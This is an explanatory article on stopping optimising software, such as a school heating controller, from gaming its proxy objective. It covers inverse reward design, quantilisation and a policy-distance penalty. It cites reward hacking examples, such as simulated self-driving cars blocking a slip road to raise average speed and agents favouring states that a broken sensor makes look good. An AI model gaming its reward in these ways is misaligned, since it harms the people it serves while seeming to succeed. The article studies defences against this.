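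### Scheduled revision

An objective can become wrong as tariffs, power stations and the use of a building change, even if the software stays the same. Fawcett and Topouzi recommend keeping headline measures under review as the energy system changes. In a large-scale example, California added an emissions signal and new rules for its subsidised batteries, although it's hard to say how much of the later improvement came from these changes.

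Pender argues that any tool for choosing retrofits must be simple and transparent, with feedback and repeated improvement based on actual results. She would show every assumption in a table that anyone can challenge, then change the assumptions one at a time to see which alter the answer. A school could do the same by raising the electricity price by 10% in its software and checking how much of the week's schedule changes. Pender illustrates her proposal with invented numbers.

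Either side can abuse the revision process. A supplier who misses a target can ask for an easier one, and an owner can tighten the target to avoid paying. Suppliers will also invest less if they expect the terms to change. The parties can avoid most of these problems by fixing the dates and reasons for revision in the contract and never applying new terms to past results.

### Treating the stated objective as evidence

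Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have proposed technical safeguards for the same problem. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward that a designer writes down as evidence of what the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they tested:

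P(stated reward, given true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in the tests)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and a larger β means the software assumes a more competent designer. The software works backwards from this formula to infer which true rewards could plausibly have led the designer to choose the stated one.

A designer might leave damp out of a heating controller's reward because humidity stayed below 60% in every test. The designer might value the harm from a day of damp air at £0, £5 or £20. The controller would have behaved the same way in the tests under all three values, so the tests can't show which is right. If a new schedule saves £3 a day but raises humidity to 70%, its net value is +£3, −£2 or −£17 a day. A controller that optimises only the stated reward would adopt the schedule, while one that plans for the worst case would reject it.

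Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a simulated grid where a robot had to reach a target. The designer's map contained only dirt, grass and the target, but 5% of the test map was lava. The robot often crossed the lava when it followed the stated reward literally, but mostly avoided it when it used inverse reward design. The method did less well when the robot first sorted the terrain with an imperfect classifier.

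This caution also rules out useful actions that the designer didn't anticipate. A controller tested only in winter might not use night air to cool a school in summer, because the winter tests gave no evidence that anyone wants that. The method also works only if the true goal is among the possibilities it considers, so it can't infer a concern about damp if the software has no information related to humidity. The researchers suggest having the software ask the designer follow-up questions, which is practical in a building where most decisions can wait a day.

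In a follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the method infers one true reward from all of them. A school could write separate rewards for a cold week in January, exams and the summer holidays, which is probably easier than writing a single reward that suits all three.

### Sampling from good actions

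Quantilisation limits how hard the software optimises. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises the proposal by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. The software starts from a set of ordinary actions, such as those people have taken in the past, ranks them by the proxy, and picks one at random from, for example, the top 10%. With that cutoff, no action is more than ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random pick from the whole set.

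Suppose a school has records of 1,000 daily heating schedules. The cheapest one shut off the fresh air and would cause £2,000 of damage if repeated. An optimiser chooses that schedule every time. A quantiliser that picks at random from the cheapest 100 has a 1 in 100 chance of choosing it, so the expected damage is £20 a day. Picking at random from all 1,000 schedules would give an expected damage of £2 a day.

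Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the guarantee for a proxy that never underestimates the true value:

Expected true value ≥ expected proxy value − k/q

Here k is the average hidden harm of the ordinary actions, and q is the fraction of those actions that the software picks from. With k at £2 and q at 0.1, the hidden harm is at most £20. If the proxy can also underestimate the true value by any amount, this guarantee no longer holds.

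Carey tested quantilisers on a simulated car, a hopping robot and a video pinball game. They beat the ordinary optimiser on the true score in all three, but they beat imitation of the human examples only on the hopping robot. Imitation did slightly better on the other two.

Repeated decisions weaken the protection. Over a 180-day heating season, the school's quantiliser has about an 84% chance of choosing the harmful schedule at least once. If it chose a new action every half hour, and the harm required three bad choices in a row, that sequence could become up to 1,000 times as likely as before. MIRI also warns that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. *Embedded Agency* adds that shrinking the fraction the system picks from will seem to improve the results while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

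The method can also help with faulty measurements. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an agent that tries every state, then picks at random among those with a high observed reward. If 20 heating settings look good, but one only because of a broken sensor, the agent has a 5% chance of choosing the bad one. An optimiser would always choose it if the broken sensor gave the best reading.

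### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues, whose definition of a hackable proxy compares a new policy with a trusted one, also offer a way to prevent hacking. Their main theorem applies to any proxy that correlates with the true goal under the trusted or "base" policy, such as a building's existing control rules. It gives a minimum for how much a new policy improves that goal:

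True gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)]

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, and ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. The last term, χ² (chi-squared), measures how much the new policy's situations and actions differ from those of the base policy. It grows quickly when the new policy spends time in situations that were rare under the base policy.

If a classroom's air was stale in 1% of hours under the old rules and is stale in 10% under the new controller, that difference alone gives a χ² of 0.82. If the air is stale in 20% of hours under the new controller, the χ² is 3.65. With a correlation of 0.8, the theorem guarantees a real improvement only if the controller raises the proxy by more than 0.54 standard deviations in the 10% case, or 1.15 in the 20% case. If the air was never stale under the old rules, the theorem gives no guarantee of improvement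 for a controller that makes it stale.

The practical method is to subtract from the proxy reward a penalty that grows with √χ². Laidlaw and colleagues tried this in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing, in a small grid world and with a chatbot. Without a penalty, optimising the proxy did worse than the base policy in all five. In the traffic simulation, for instance, self-driving cars rewarded for average speed blocked a slip road so that the motorway could flow freely.

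With the penalty, the results beat the base policy in all five, but by very different amounts. The best version closed about 86% of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true goal for insulin dosing, and only about 16% in the pandemic simulation.

The insulin test also shows why the penalty should cover the situations the agent reaches as well as its actions. An agent that gave only slightly less insulin at each step could still let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. A controller that supplies slightly less heat every half hour could leave a heavy building cold within days.

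These results somewhat overstate the method's performance, because they use the penalty strength that gave the best true outcome, and an operator who can't measure the true goal can't choose the strength that way. The operator could take a value from the theorem, but calculating it requires an estimate of ρ. Staying close to the old rules also gives up improvements that were never tried under them.

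Hard limits and backup rules have been part of trials in working buildings, but none of the tests by Hadfield-Menell, Carey or Laidlaw and their colleagues involved a building. The DeepMind controller also acted more cautiously when its networks' predictions differed. This resembles inverse reward design, although the predictions were about physics rather than what people wanted. An engineer who keeps each setting within a degree or two of what the old rules would choose is using a rough version of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty.

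### A specification for one school

The following specification is for an imaginary secondary school with 30 classrooms and heat pumps. Its numbers are illustrative, and a real school would begin with its legal duties on temperature and ventilation. The goal is to lower the emissions from heating while pupils stay warm and have fresh air. The software minimises:

J = Σ Eₜ × (pₜ + λ × mₜ)

For each half hour, Eₜ is the electricity used, pₜ is its price and mₜ is the short-run marginal emissions factor. The carbon price λ is £300 a tonne, or 30p per kg. Suppose electricity costs 15p per kWh in one half hour, with an emissions factor of 0.40 kg per kWh, and 20p in another, with a factor of 0.10. Adding the carbon cost gives scores of 27p and 23p per kWh, so the software chooses the second half hour, although its electricity costs more. If the carbon price were below about £167 a tonne, it would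 choose the first.

| Item | Rule | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price | £300 a tonne | Council |
| Emissions factor | Half-hourly forecast | Data provider chosen by the council |
| Temperature | 19–25°C in occupied classrooms | Head teacher, after asking staff and pupils |
| Stale air | At most 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide in occupied classrooms | Council's health and safety officer |
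| Humidity | At most 65% | Council's building surveyor |
| Baseline | Monthly kWh = 3,000 + 100 × degree-days + 400 × school days | Independent analyst on a flat fee |
| Audit | Six random classrooms each term, plus a count of portable heaters | School governors |

The supplier designs the forecasts and the search but does not set any of the numbers used to calculate its pay. If the limits conflict on a very cold day, the software keeps the air fresh, lets the temperature fall to 18°C for up to an hour and alerts the caretaker. If it finds no permitted action, the system goes back to the old control rules.

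In a year with 1,880 degree-days and 190 school days, the baseline is 300,000 kWh, which costs £60,000 at an average of 20p per kWh. The school also runs the old rules for five randomly chosen weeks a year to check the baseline. The supplier receives £900 plus 10% of the measured saving. With a true saving of £3,000 it earns £1,200, the same as under the 40% share described earlier. Under the new terms, cooling the classrooms by a degree would earn it only £360 more, and a baseline 3% too high would earn it only £180 more.

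The audit is small, so it will miss some problems. If three of the 30 classrooms have stale air that the fixed sensors don't show, one visit to six rooms has about a 50% chance of missing all three. Over three terms, that chance falls to about 12%.

The council and governors review all the numbers every summer. They also review them early if any of these things happens:

- A handheld meter finds a classroom outside the limits while its fixed sensor shows it within them.
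- Staff bring in more than three portable heaters.
- A new tariff or emissions method changes more than a tenth of the weekly schedule.
- The school changes its hours, rooms or equipment enough to make the baseline wrong.
- The measured saving exceeds 15%, which is more likely to indicate an error or a cold building than a triumph.
- The supplier installs a more powerful optimiser or gives the software new settings to control.

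In the first two cases, the affected rooms run on the old rules until someone finds the cause. In the last case, the new software proposes schedules for two weeks without carrying them out, and the caretaker and the analyst look for any that the old software would never have chosen. The existing limits may have been enough only because the old software never found a harmful schedule that they allowed.
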